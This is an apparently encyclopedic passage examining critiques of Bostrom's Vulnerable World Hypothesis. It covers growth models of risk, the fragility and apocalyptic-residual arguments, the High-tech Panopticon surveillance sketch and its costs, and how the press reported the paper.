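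They then add a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce risk. Dangerous technology raises δ, but the planner becomes more willing to pay for safety as people get richer, for the same reason that Jones's player stops pulling the trigger. In their main model, long-run survival is possible only if γ is above 1. In an illustrative simulation, δ is 0.1 percent a year today and starts to fall about 25 years from now. The chance of surviving forever is about 65 percent, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some parameters to make the illustration clear, so the 65 percent is not a forecast.

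These models differ most from Bostrom's hypothesis in assuming a planner who can set safety policy for the whole of civilization and have everyone follow it. Such a planner has already solved much of the problem of policing and global governance, and Bostrom's hypothesis is about a world without that capacity. The economists also study extinction or an equally permanent loss, which is much worse than the minimum destruction set by his 15 percent threshold. A falling risk under good policy is therefore compatible with the hypothesis, and might even be an example of its exception. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their result may weaken or reverse if policy is far from optimal.

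For transition risk, the case closest to the urn, the effect of faster growth is less clear. Without any safety policy, it depends on whether running experiments at the same time is more dangerous than running them one after another. If it is more dangerous, faster growth raises the total risk, and if it is less dangerous, faster growth lowers it. If it makes no difference, as in Jones's roulette model, only the number of draws matters, not their speed. Stopping completely is always safest for transition risk, the reverse of the result for state risk. A good safety policy makes it more likely that faster growth lowers the risk, partly because one measure can cover many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases does this, but protective equipment that every laboratory has to buy does not.

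Economists have drawn different advice from this work. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) concludes from standard models that richer societies "pivot to safety", and takes this to support giving safety more weight than faster growth, other things being equal. By contrast, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, find that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, transition risk can limit that rate, but the rate stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

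The newsletter used this argument to advise executives that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." Trammell and Aschenbrenner had warned in 2024 against using their argument to oppose regulation of risky technologies. In their model, growth reduces risk largely because it leads to severe regulation sooner.

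## Is the hypothesis itself plausible?

The growth models assume a level of risk, so they give no evidence about whether capabilities of the kind Bostrom fears exist. Experiments can't easily provide it either. Nielsen points out that the hypothesis covers every technology people might ever develop, far more than they can explore, and that it matters most before anybody has tested it. If somebody invented a cheap device tomorrow and wiped out humanity with it, that would refute the view that no such device is possible, but it wouldn't show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable.

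Nielsen thinks people can still judge how plausible the hypothesis is from what they know. Humans probably did not suspect the processes behind fire, nuclear weapons and pandemics until they encountered them, and he takes this as a reason for caution.

### The Friendly World Hypothesis

Nielsen proposes an alternative, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which he calls a very rough converse of Bostrom's. Under this hypothesis, humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if it stays in the semi-anarchic default condition.

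Nielsen could have used the plain negation of Bostrom's hypothesis as his alternative, which would have guaranteed that exactly one of the two is true. He regards that as a minor benefit and writes that "several things go wrong" with the idea, without listing them. One problem is that the negation can be true of a world nobody would call friendly. Suppose humanity has an even chance of someday reaching capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, and will otherwise stay safe. Bostrom's hypothesis is false of that world, because it says that people will reach such capabilities, not that they might. Nielsen prefers an alternative that is interesting in its own right, with a continuum of positions between it and Bostrom's hypothesis.

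With his wording, both hypotheses can be false, as in the world with the even chance, where reaching such capabilities is neither certain nor extremely unlikely. Both can also be true, because Nielsen's hypothesis concerns the end of civilization and Bostrom's threshold is much lower. A world that is bound to suffer an engineered plague that kills a fifth of humanity, but never faces anything worse, is vulnerable by Bostrom's definition and friendly by Nielsen's. Evidence against one hypothesis is therefore not necessarily evidence for the other.

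For most of his life Nielsen implicitly believed in a friendly world. He held that people should pursue science aggressively and restrict only obviously harmful applications, such as leaded gasoline and asbestos, not the underlying research. Bostrom's hypothesis has made him doubt that this principle should apply to basic science forever. He thinks it made sense to assume a friendly world while even medium-scale destruction was extremely difficult, but that the past hundred years should have made people reconsider. He expected some people to believe instinctively in cheap recipes for catastrophe and others not to, but he also met a third group who would rather not discuss the question, which lets them keep the old assumption without defending it.

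The inhabitants of his magnesium-sand planet would have belonged to the second group with good reason, since they had never seen a fire. But their main protection was their ignorance of chemistry. If the first chemist to make a spark outdoors burned the planet by mistake, that would be a Type-0 disaster. If chemists understood the danger in time but the knowledge spread, the planet would have a Type-1 vulnerability that one resentful person could exploit.

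The example makes it plausible that a world can be vulnerable for a very long time without anyone suspecting it, but it doesn't make it likely that Earth is such a world. People on Earth have been burning things for a long time and know far more about how their surroundings burn than Nielsen's aliens did.

### What can physicists rule out?

Expert confidence has been a poor guide before. Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the American armed forces at the end of the Second World War, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen notes that Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy in Annapolis. His mistake was natural, because it sounds absurd to anyone who doesn't know some relativity and particle physics that quickly bringing together two lumps of metal, each light enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city.

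Nielsen also estimates what a bomb's energy is worth. A one-kiloton explosion releases a little over 4 trillion joules, which would cost about $50,000 as wholesale electricity. An American B83 thermonuclear bomb cost even less per kiloton, about $8,000 in 2023 dollars. Energy therefore doesn't explain why nuclear weapons are expensive, and no general rule of physics seems to require great destruction to be expensive.

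That leaves open whether a cheap method exists. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2026) considers a scenario close to easy nukes, in which a discovery like cold fusion provides both cheap, clean energy and cheap, devastating radiation weapons. He sees "no plausible reason" to expect such a discovery. He also doesn't expect other new ways of releasing energy from subatomic physics, given the field's progress since the 1930s and nearly all serious theories about what lies beyond the known particles. Kent does not mention Bostrom's hypothesis and looks only about 30 years ahead, but his judgement still counts against the most literal version of the easy-nukes story. It doesn't apply to biology, because a pathogen can multiply without any new physics.

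Kent is less reassuring about Type-0 accidents. In 2000 he criticised the risk assessments for strangelets, the hypothetical particles in Bostrom's example. An upper bound of 2 in 100,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth, multiplied by the roughly six billion people then alive, allows for more than 100,000 expected deaths. If future generations count too, Kent's very rough figure is 10 trillion. He recalls that colleagues resisted even the elementary point that a risk should be weighed by its impact as well as its probability.

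Kent also warns against relying too heavily on multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. Anyone can invent a hypothesis with a minuscule probability and an enormous harm, and a person who took all such hypotheses seriously could never decide anything. He therefore wants some confidence that the probability is not too low, and a comparison with rival dangers. Bostrom's general hypothesis does not depend on tiny probabilities, but the warning applies to anyone who treats each imaginable black ball as a reason for drastic action.

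Nielsen suspects that much of the disagreement comes from people's training. Physicists, chemists and biologists have seen simple rules produce astonishing effects, such as superfluidity and nuclear chain reactions, so they expect nature to hold more surprises. Economists and security experts have different intuitions about what is possible and what people can defend against. He admits that such intuitions are not a very satisfactory basis for believing or disbelieving the hypothesis.

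### Collapse without a black ball

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), Manheim argues that an accumulation of white and gray balls could destroy civilization. Each new technology might be useful and fairly harmless, but together they could form a system so complex and interdependent that a shock brings all of it down. He therefore holds that proving no single technology can destroy civilization would not refute the precise version of the hypothesis.

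In a 2018 draft, Manheim described a world in which "ever-smaller shocks" become likely to cause complete collapse. In the final version, published in the journal *Futures*, he drops that phrase and claims that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will increase until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

Manheim illustrates the trend with farming. An efficient farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and if something went wrong, the farmer could often borrow from a neighbour. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialized computer chips, an internet connection and software on distant servers. If the servers fail, a grower may be unable to irrigate, and a dairy farmer may not know how much feed is left.

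The simplest model is a system that works only if every part works. If part *i* fails with probability *Fᵢ*, independently of the others, the whole system fails with probability 1 − ∏(1 − *Fᵢ*). If each part has a 1 percent chance of failing in a year, a system with 10 parts has about a 10 percent chance of failing that year, and one with 100 parts has a 63 percent chance. Giving each of the 100 parts an independent spare reduces the chance to about 1 percent, so complexity alone does not make failure likely. But if a spare runs the same software as the original, one bug can disable both.

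For this reason Manheim doubts that technology will become resilient by itself, as ecosystems often do. In an ecosystem, several species may be able to fill the same role. Engineers usually remove such duplication because it is inefficient, and the backups they keep tend to be nearly identical to the originals. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, for example, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory. Shared weaknesses can also arise without a monopoly, as with the Spectre security flaws, which affected processors across the industry because their designers had all used the same general technique.

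Companies try to avoid failures, but Manheim argues that they will do too little. A company can lose no more than its own existence, even if its failure would harm many others, so it spends less on resilience than would be best for society. Moderate spending could make things worse, because people learn where a system is weak from small failures. If those become rare, engineers may build four or five steps past the point of safety before anything goes wrong. By then it may be impossible to return to the older technology, because the machines have been scrapped and the people who could run them have retired.

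The hypothesis depends on three assumptions, and Manheim accepts that it fails if any one of them is false:

- In at least one critical system, such as agriculture or transport, new technology keeps increasing efficiency at the expense of resilience.
- Economic growth does not create such abundance that people can easily afford to make everything robust.
- Weaknesses remain hard to find, so that some failures always come as a surprise.

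A collapse of civilization also requires that people be unable to return to simpler systems, that failures be rare enough for excessive complexity to build up, and that the failures then spread or happen together. Manheim finds each condition plausible and offers some evidence for it, but that does not make it nearly certain that all of them hold. His real cases also fall far short of collapse. When the sales software company Salesforce went offline, for example, many businesses briefly had to stop selling. In the 2018 draft he conceded that some self-sufficient group would probably survive even a near-total loss of food supplies, unless desperate neighbours found it. This concession matters less for Bostrom's hypothesis, which requires only 15 percent of humanity to die.

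Other research gives the general idea some support. *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience* describes a simulation based on the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's theory that societies benefit less from each addition to their complexity. The simulated society can add only one layer of administration, but the paper considers this enough to make a case that complexity directly contributes to collapse. It also acknowledges that the model has no population growth and treats resources as an abstract quantity of energy. The simulation therefore shows that the mechanism can work, but not how strong it is in real societies. *Extinction of the human species*, a survey of possible causes, finds that many of them could cause a global catastrophe but would be unlikely to wipe out humanity on their own. Combinations may be more dangerous, for example if a first disaster cuts off power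 and food and quickly makes cities uninhabitable.

Manheim presents fragility as a fifth possibility beside Bostrom's four types, though it overlaps with two of them. As Manheim notes, companies that each spend slightly too little on resilience are much like the drivers and farmers in Bostrom's climate example. If nobody can see the weakness, the case is closer to Type-0, because even perfectly coordinated people might go ahead, believing the system was safe.

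Manheim and Bostrom differ most over remedies. Manheim agrees that restricting technology and governing it globally would plausibly help a great deal, but he thinks changing people's motives and policing them would not, because a fragile world can collapse without anyone wanting it to. A worldwide surveillance network might even make the world more fragile, since it would be another vast, uniform system on which everything depends. He would rather have research funders consider how each technology affects the whole system, invest in technologies that make it more resilient, and look for hidden weaknesses. Bostrom's idea of selective restraint is harder to apply to this kind of fragility, because no particular invention is the dangerous one.

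### A citation about a different kind of vulnerability

Ćirković listed Liedo and Rueda's *In Defense of Posthuman Vulnerability* (2021) among the works in which scholars had already critically discussed Bostrom's policy suggestions. But Liedo and Rueda mention the hypothesis only once, in a footnote, and neither accept nor dispute it. They write there that institutions, societies and perhaps "our planetary existence" can also be vulnerable, cite Bostrom on the last of these, and leave the issue out of the article.

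Liedo and Rueda argue against the philosopher Michael Hauskeller, who sees human vulnerability as fundamentally incompatible with transhumanism, the movement to enhance people through technology. By vulnerability he mainly means that people can be wounded and will die. Liedo and Rueda reply that enhanced people would still be vulnerable in some ways, and that some vulnerability is worth keeping because it leads people to care for one another. They defend a moderate transhumanism that reduces particular harms without aiming at invulnerability. They draw on Bostrom, but mainly on his earlier writings about posthuman life.

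### How many people would do it?

Bostrom's case for Type-1 vulnerabilities depends on the existence of an "apocalyptic residual", people who want to cause mass destruction. His main argument is that if any randomly chosen person has some small chance of wanting this, a population of billions will contain many who do. He lists ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity as possible motives, and expects the first attack to give more people the idea. He also mentions that al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

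This is a good argument that the number is not zero, but it cannot show how large the number is. Bostrom calls his figure of more than one in a million, or about 8,000 people, plausible, but he does not derive it from data.

Zachary Kallenborn and Gary Ackerman, who study terrorism and unconventional weapons, use almost the same reasoning but reach a much smaller minimum. In *Existential Terrorism* (2023), they think it almost certain that, in a world of eight billion, "at least a handful" of people will decide to exterminate humanity. A handful is roughly a thousandth of 8,000. Much of the gap may come from counting different groups. Someone who would blow up a city for revenge or ransom fits Bostrom's easy-nukes story but may not want to end the human race.

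The philosopher Émile Torres set out the stricter test in *Agential Risks* (2016), three years before *Global Policy* published Bostrom's paper. Torres imagines a future in which every person on Earth can reach a "doomsday button" and asks who would press it. To want human extinction, a person must be both suicidal and "omnicidal", wanting everyone else to die too. This excludes most states and political terrorists, including North Korea and al-Qaeda, because they want to change the world and live in it afterwards. Even suicide bombers usually die so that their group can survive. Torres uses Bostrom's earlier definition of existential risk but complains that researchers in the field had studied dangerous tools in detail and almost ignored the people who might use them.

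Torres thinks individuals with private grievances may be the most numerous group. One example is the two students who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999. They had planned to kill many more with propane bombs, which failed to explode in a cafeteria holding 488 students. Torres believes they would have pressed the button. Another example is Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who armoured a bulldozer in 2004 and knocked down buildings in his town for more than two hours after a zoning dispute. He killed only himself, and Torres takes him as a model for somebody who might destroy civilization without wanting to hurt anyone. These comparisons are speculative, because the attackers hated a school or a town rather than humanity, and nobody can find out whether their hatred would have widened if they had had a more powerful weapon.

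A few cases are clearer. Aum Shinrikyo hoped to set off an apocalyptic war and sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and even a device for causing earthquakes. Its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured thousands. RISE, a radical environmental group, wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. The Irregular Warfare Initiative article *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat* places the group in Chicago in the 1970s and describes such motives as "by no means common among terrorists". Both groups expected some people to survive, so they would fail Torres's test for extinction, but they could still have passed Bostrom's threshold for devastation if they had the means.

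Kallenborn and Ackerman add that, at present, harm on this scale is much harder for one person to cause than for a group, and that a group's members usually have to share a motive. Bostrom largely leaves this out. Depression or a personal grudge won't unite a group, so it needs an ideology, and few ideologies call for the end of the world. The plausible ones are a belief that the world must be destroyed before a better one can begin, a form of environmentalism that regards humanity as a disease, and the philosophical view that ending all life would be kind because it would end suffering. No violent group is known to have explicitly adopted the last of these. Many people who believe in a coming apocalypse don't try to bring it about.

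This affects some of Bostrom's scenarios more than others. He thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years if a team of five could make a pathogen that kills billions. But 8,000 potential mass murderers scattered around the world, most with private motives, would not easily form teams of five. In the "easy nukes" scenario, each could act alone. The danger from the residual therefore depends on how far technology reduces the need for collaborators.

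Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorism is extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term. They also describe how difficult work in biotechnology is becoming easier. In 2017 a fairly small company synthesized horsepox, a harmless relative of smallpox. Student teams now win competitions with work that only experienced staff in advanced laboratories could do several years earlier. Their conclusion is compatible with Bostrom's hypothesis, which isn't limited to any period.

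### What would halving the residual achieve?

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows whether a catastrophe using a future technology would require one willing person, a hundred or several thousand, so his estimate assumes that each order of magnitude is roughly equally likely (a log-uniform prior). Under this assumption, a requirement of 1 to 10 people is as probable as one of 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000.

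Let *R* be the number of people in the residual, and suppose the number required to cause disaster is equally likely to lie anywhere, on a logarithmic scale, in the *n* orders of magnitude below *R*. (If it were above *R*, there would be too few willing people and the technology would not count as a Type-1 vulnerability.) Halving *R* averts disaster only if the number required lies between *R*/2 and *R*. That interval is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30, wide on the logarithmic scale, so the risk falls by a fraction of 0.30/*n*. The reduction is 10 percent if *n* is three and 5 percent if *n* is six. If *R* is 8,000 and the smallest possible requirement is one person, *n* is 3.9 and the reduction is about 8 percent.

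The result depends heavily on the prior. The table shows how much of the risk disappears as the number of people falls from 8,000, under Bostrom's assumption and two others.

| People left in the residual | Each order of magnitude equally likely | Each number from 1 to 8,000 equally likely | One person always enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 8% | 50% | 0% |
| 800 | 26% | 90% | 0% |
| 80 | 51% | 99% | 0% |
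| 8 | 77% | 99.9% | 0% |

If every possible number of people required is equally likely, most of the possibilities are in the thousands, and halving the residual halves the risk. If one person is always enough, only reducing the residual to zero helps. Bostrom's prior lies between these extremes and is only an expression of ignorance, though a reasonable one. Even under his prior, cutting the residual by 99 percent would remove about half the risk.

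His own illustration suggests that halving the number of potential attackers might achieve even less than he says. He supposes that a new technology might let an average person kill one million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone, with roughly equal probability. If each attacker killed one million, about 1,200 could kill 15 percent of humanity. Halving a group of 8,000 people who were ready and able to attack would leave 4,000, still enough in every case. The reduction would help only if many of them would fail or never try.

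The calculation also leaves out time. Suppose one success would be enough to cause the disaster, and the whole residual would produce one every five years on average. Halving the residual would increase the average wait to ten years. The disaster would still come if nothing else changed, but the extra five years might be enough to develop a vaccine or some other defence. The gain could be greater just after a discovery, when only a few specialists know how to use it. Bostrom accepts that screening applicants to the relevant laboratories could then make "a meaningful dent" in the risk.

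### The Ye Wenjie effect

These calculations treat the size of the residual as given. Ćirković objects that membership in the residual changes, as it does in the richest 1 percent, and that Bostrom says little about how people come to join it. Ćirković argues that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of those who do, which he calls the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*.

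In the novel, Ye is a young astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. The authorities brand her a traitor and send her to a labour brigade, and the military later recruits her for a secret radio base. There she receives a message from an alien who urges humanity to stay silent. Ye has come to despise her own species, so she replies and invites an invasion. She later murders people to keep the secret and helps lead a movement that supports the invaders.

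If the effect is real, surveillance could enlarge the group it is supposed to stop. Ćirković describes a vicious circle in which governments gradually increase surveillance and policing, society drifts towards totalitarianism, more people come to hate the world, and the danger grows. He thinks this would especially worsen Type-1 and Type-2a vulnerabilities. He grants that a totalitarian state might be good at preventing Type-2b disasters, because it would notice large numbers of people doing the same harmful thing. He reads Bostrom's measures as proportionate to the threat, so he does not accuse him of promoting totalitarianism. He also accepts that something like the High-tech Panopticon could prove necessary if humanity is unlucky.

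Ćirković's main evidence is the novel. He finds its portrait of Ye so persuasive that he proposes to use it as a scenario in risk research, and he defends the use of fiction by noting that an H. G. Wells novel about atomic war inspired Szilard. A novel can suggest a good idea, as Wells's did, but it can't show how common a type of person is. He also cites scholars such as Hannah Arendt on the morbid side of totalitarian movements and quotes the Spanish fascist slogan "Long live death!", but he gives no data on where would-be destroyers of civilization come from. Even the novel is mixed evidence, because Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire motivated by radical environmentalism.

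The real cases do not fit the theory well. The Columbine killers, Heemeyer and RISE came from the United States, and Aum Shinrikyo from democratic Japan. This is a small sample, and it may be biased because dictatorships hide their failures, but it suggests free societies can produce such people. Ćirković could reply that he uses "totalitarianism" to cover ideologies as well as regimes, so an authoritarian sect like Aum might count. But the more broadly he defines the term, the less the effect can show about government surveillance.

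Even if surveillance creates enemies, it might stop more of them than it creates. Suppose it doubles the residual from 8,000 to 16,000. If it catches 99.9 percent of them, 16 get through, far fewer than 8,000 but still too many if one is enough. If it catches only 40 percent, 9,600 get through, and the world is worse off than with no surveillance. Ćirković's circle is therefore most dangerous while a government is still building its system, because the system's oppression may create enemies before it can reliably stop them.

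## Does the argument justify mass surveillance and global government?

How well surveillance would work depends on what is built and who runs it. Bostrom describes such a system most fully in the High-tech Panopticon, a single long paragraph that has been debated more than anything else in the paper except perhaps the urn.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously sends encrypted video and sound to remote computers, where software classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "patriot monitoring station", an office complex that never closes. A "freedom officer" watches and listens, then decides whether to question the wearer through the tag, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. The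 police may arrest people who ignore repeated warnings. People may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles.

Bostrom's sketch of the surveillance system includes some protections. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them, and both software and human overseers monitor the officers. Bostrom explains in a footnote that he chose the Orwellian name to remind readers of all the ways people could use such a system.

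Bostrom writes that if the system came to cost around $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world GDP. About 7.6 billion people were alive in 2018, when he circulated the working paper, so the total would have been about $1.06 trillion a year. That is under 1 percent of world GDP at purchasing power parity, but not at market exchange rates. Purchasing power parity adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, which makes world output look larger.

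| | Market exchange rates | Purchasing power parity |
|---|---|---|
| World GDP in 2018, roughly | $86 trillion | $130 trillion |
| Share needed at $140 per person | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Price per person that equals 1% | $113 | $171 |

The claim is therefore right at purchasing power parity and somewhat wrong at market rates. Cameras and chips sell at world prices, while officers earn local wages, so a mixture of the two measures would be fairest. The result is close to 1 percent either way, so the choice of measure matters little. But the relative cost varies widely between countries. In a country that produces $700 per person a year, the same tag would cost a fifth of output.

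The $140 is also a supposition, since Bostrom does not estimate the actual cost of the tags, storage and staff. Theaggregate staff alone could be large. If the software flagged each wearer once a month and each review took five minutes, officers would review about 250 million clips a day. That would take 21 million hours, or eight hours of work a day for 2.6 million people.

The software's error rate matters more than its price. Bostrom imagines that a frightened society without universal monitoring might lock up anyone judged, on the basis of "unreliable indicators", to have a greater than 1 percent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He thinks that after a few cities had been lost, there would be strong public support for imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The table shows how accurate a test would have to be to reach that ratio, if one person in a million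 is a plotter and the test catches all 8,000 of them.

| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Number flagged worldwide | Innocent people per plotter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 1 |

A ratio of a hundred to one, which sounds brutal, would thus require a test that clears 99.99 percent of innocent people. A test that cleared 99 percent would put 80 million innocent people in prison. Bostrom mentions two milder policies in footnotes. One would deny people under weak suspicion access to the necessary equipment, and the other would require only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" to wear tags. Both would do much less harm to each innocent person, but neither would stop a plotter whom the indicators had missed.

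### What does the paper recommend?

Bostrom makes his most forceful statement on the subject in the policy summary at the head of the paper. He writes that civilization "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to have a general capacity to deal with inventions that put mass destruction in everyone's hands. In some scenarios, the system would have to exist before the invention. The conclusion, however, offers only a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and a few pages earlier Bostrom declines to judge the overall balance.

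These passages are compatible. A surgeon can tell a patient that only amputation would be certain to stop an infection, and still leave open whether to amputate. In the summary, Bostrom describes what general protection would require. His *pro tanto* claim is that this counts in favour of the two general measures, so people should view them more favourably than before. He never claims that governments should build the Panopticon. He suggests that people might sensibly start with the partial measures in biology, which are much more modest.

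The powers Bostrom has in mind are also narrower than "mass surveillance and world government" suggests. His argument supports a capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and to settle disputes between states that would otherwise end in devastation. It gives no reason for a world authority to set taxes or run schools. In another respect, though, Bostrom goes further than most summaries report. He writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would "theoretically be satisfactory" if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. The hypothesis requires only stability, which an illegitimate government might provide.

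Whether the general measures are worth having depends on quantities that Bostrom leaves for others to settle. Let *p* be the probability that the world is vulnerable, and *e* the share of the resulting danger that the measures would remove. Let *q* be the probability that the measures lead to a lasting global tyranny, and *k* how many times worse than devastation the tyranny would be. Leaving aside everyday benefits and drawbacks, the measures are worth having only if *p* × *e* is greater than *k* × *q*.

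If *p* is 10 percent, *e* is 80 percent and *k* is 1, the measures would be worth having if the risk of tyranny were below 8 percent. If tyranny would be five times as bad, because it might never end, the risk would have to be below 1.6 percent. Bostrom says the strength of his reason is roughly proportional to *p*, the probability of the hypothesis. But he does not estimate the risk of tyranny, *q*, or its relative badness, *k*, and without those estimates the argument can't justify either measure.

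Readers have nevertheless disagreed about what Bostrom was recommending. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an entry in a contest for criticism of effective altruism, calls the Panopticon "Bostrom's plan" and describes it as a supposed solution to every black ball. A commenter objected, pointing out that Bostrom calls continuous surveillance in every state indispensable only in a particular case, a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release. The essayist admitted to some sloppy wording but replied, citing the policy summary, that Bostrom does recommend the Panopticon if preventing catastrophe is the only thing that counts.

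A second commenter agreed that the essay overstated Bostrom's position, but thought Bostrom should have been clearer because so many people had come away with the same impression. That seems right. The essayist's reading is wrong even if avoiding catastrophe is the only test, because surveillance that increased other catastrophic risks would fail it. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that either surveillance or global government might raise total vulnerability.

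Ćirković considers the measures proportionate to the threat and sided with Bostrom against the security scholars Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry. His defence depends on the threat being real, since measures proportionate to "easy nukes" would be far out of proportion to anything that exists today.

### How the press told it

A reader commenting on Bostrom's working paper warned that the Panopticon was clearly an extreme hypothetical but seemed "destined to be picked up and reported" as a policy recommendation, especially since Bostrom went on to estimate its cost. The reader suggested making the section drier. The journal version kept the tag, the officers and the $140 cost estimate.

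Early press coverage seemed better than predicted. Kelsey Piper covered the working paper for Vox in November 2018, under a headline about technological progress making it likelier than ever that humans would destroy themselves. This stated the hypothesis with more confidence than Bostrom has. In a headline the same month, Vanity Fair used only the image, calling the idea the "black ball" hypothesis and asking whether gene editing was more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Readers on the forum thought that Vox and the Financial Times had both handled the paper with nuance. Analytics India Magazine was an exception. Its December headline attributed to Bostrom the claim that a world government could avert an AI doomsday, leaving out mass surveillance and mentioning only one technology.

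The emphasis changed around the April 2019 TED conference. In the session, transcribed in Amara's *How civilization could destroy itself*, the head of TED, Chris Anderson, took Bostrom through the urn, the types of vulnerability and the four responses. When they discussed surveillance, Bostrom showed a picture of the necklace and got a laugh by joking that, to make it more acceptable, one could "just call it the 'freedom tag'". The name sounded like marketing on stage, although Bostrom had meant it as a warning in the paper.

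Bostrom soon interrupted the discussion to stress the "huge downsides" and "massive risks" of both general measures. He said he was only pointing out that, if humanity was lucky, these might be the only ways to survive a black ball. Anderson argued for global governance more enthusiastically than Bostrom. He said that people had centralized force in a state when roving bands of criminals could take over a society, and that the power of one person to kill everybody might eventually require the same step at world level. Bostrom agreed that political organization had grown in scale over history, but turned immediately to the risks.

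Much of the coverage over the next ten days put surveillance first. Futurism's headline had a professor saying that total surveillance was the only way to save humanity. Business Insider's said that mass surveillance "might be" the only way, and described Bostrom as a philosopher who had inspired Elon Musk. Both included the policy but left out the condition that makes sense of it. Wired's headline, about technology that could end humanity and how to stop it, was closer to the paper's own order. The Next Web (2019) introduced the urn with a story about a deranged villain holding the world hostage, which fits a Type-1 vulnerability but leaves out the other three types, none of which requires a deranged actor.

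The clearest gap between headline and source is in Cherwell, the student newspaper at Bostrom's own university. Its article *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor* opens by reporting that he had put forward a case for mass government surveillance. Further down, Bostrom tells the paper that his work "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" and repeats the conditional claim about what general protection would require. According to the article, artificial intelligence would monitor the data and alert human officers to signs of a possible "black ball" idea. In Bostrom's sketch, the system looks for suspicious activity, such as preparations for an attack, rather than for ideas. When the university announced the same TED session, it asked whether there is a level of technology at which civilization is destroyed by default and did not mention surveillance.

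Bostrom and van der Merwe wrote their 2021 essay for Aeon after seeing how readers had reacted to the argument. They kept the freedom tag, the hundred innocent prisoners and the refusal to judge the overall balance. They left out the $140 figure, the definition of devastation, the phrase *pro tanto*, the statement that the reason for stronger governance is only as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and the passage that limits the argument to acts nearly everyone condemns. General readers can do without the Latin, but they also lost the qualifications that showed how far the argument was meant to reach.

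The Aeon version is stricter than the original on one point: if a weapon is destructive and easy enough, "even a single person" evading the surveillance network would be completely unacceptable, whereas in the journal Bostrom had applied that standard to a single state. It is also more specific about moderate policies, proposing that governments give the Biological Weapons Convention more money and powers of verification. Its title and subtitle are questions about how vulnerable the world is and how far people would go to stop a technology that could end civilization. Mind Matters (2021), a news site about natural and artificial intelligence, summarized the essay fairly, reporting that its authors "contemplate" surveillance and global government as a possible solution.

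### Could the world wait for a warning?

Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to build these systems after a black ball came into view. A good laboratory might publish a result in *Science* one week, and a blogger might explain soon afterwards how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. The authorities would then have days or even hours to respond, but a surveillance network that covers everybody takes many years to build.

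He is just as doubtful about last-minute cooperation between states. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that the danger of nuclear annihilation was real, and they could have reduced it substantially by scrapping most of their weapons. This would also have saved a lot of money, since the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms. Yet after decades of effort they achieved only limited disarmament. He notes that holdouts and domestic opposition can delay an agreement for years, and by the time one country is ready to sign, another may have changed its mind.

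This history is at least as discouraging for someone who wants to act early. If states would not give up much power to escape a danger they could all see, they are unlikely to give up more to escape one that may not exist.

As a compromise, Bostrom proposes building the capacity for intense surveillance in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warns that cameras installed in every home and activated only by warrant might be used strictly within the law for years, but would be hard to remove if somebody worse took charge. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building such a system is risky even if nobody intends to misuse it. But he argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one from being started in a panic, which could lower the total risk of tyranny.

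This reply may be right, but it assumes that the careful project would make the later one unnecessary. A panicked government might instead take over the existing system. The reply is strongest if the early system has limits that such a government could not quickly remove, and weakest if the only limit is a law.

### Can governance be trusted with extreme cases?

In his 2018 reply, Hanson objected that Bostrom treats the drawbacks of stronger governance too briefly. He wrote that a long literature covers both the benefits and the problems of more governance, but Bostrom had projected only the benefits into the future. If Bostrom could look for advantages that nobody had yet appreciated, Hanson argued, somebody should also look for new disadvantages.

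Hanson cites the lawyers' warning that bad cases make bad law. He argues that some very unlikely scenarios with extreme outcomes call for more governance and others for less, and that it may be very hard to weigh them against each other. He also thinks existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and suggests the policy world's response to early fears about nanotechnology as a case to study. He would prefer to improve the quality of governance first, so that people can have more of its benefits with fewer of its drawbacks.

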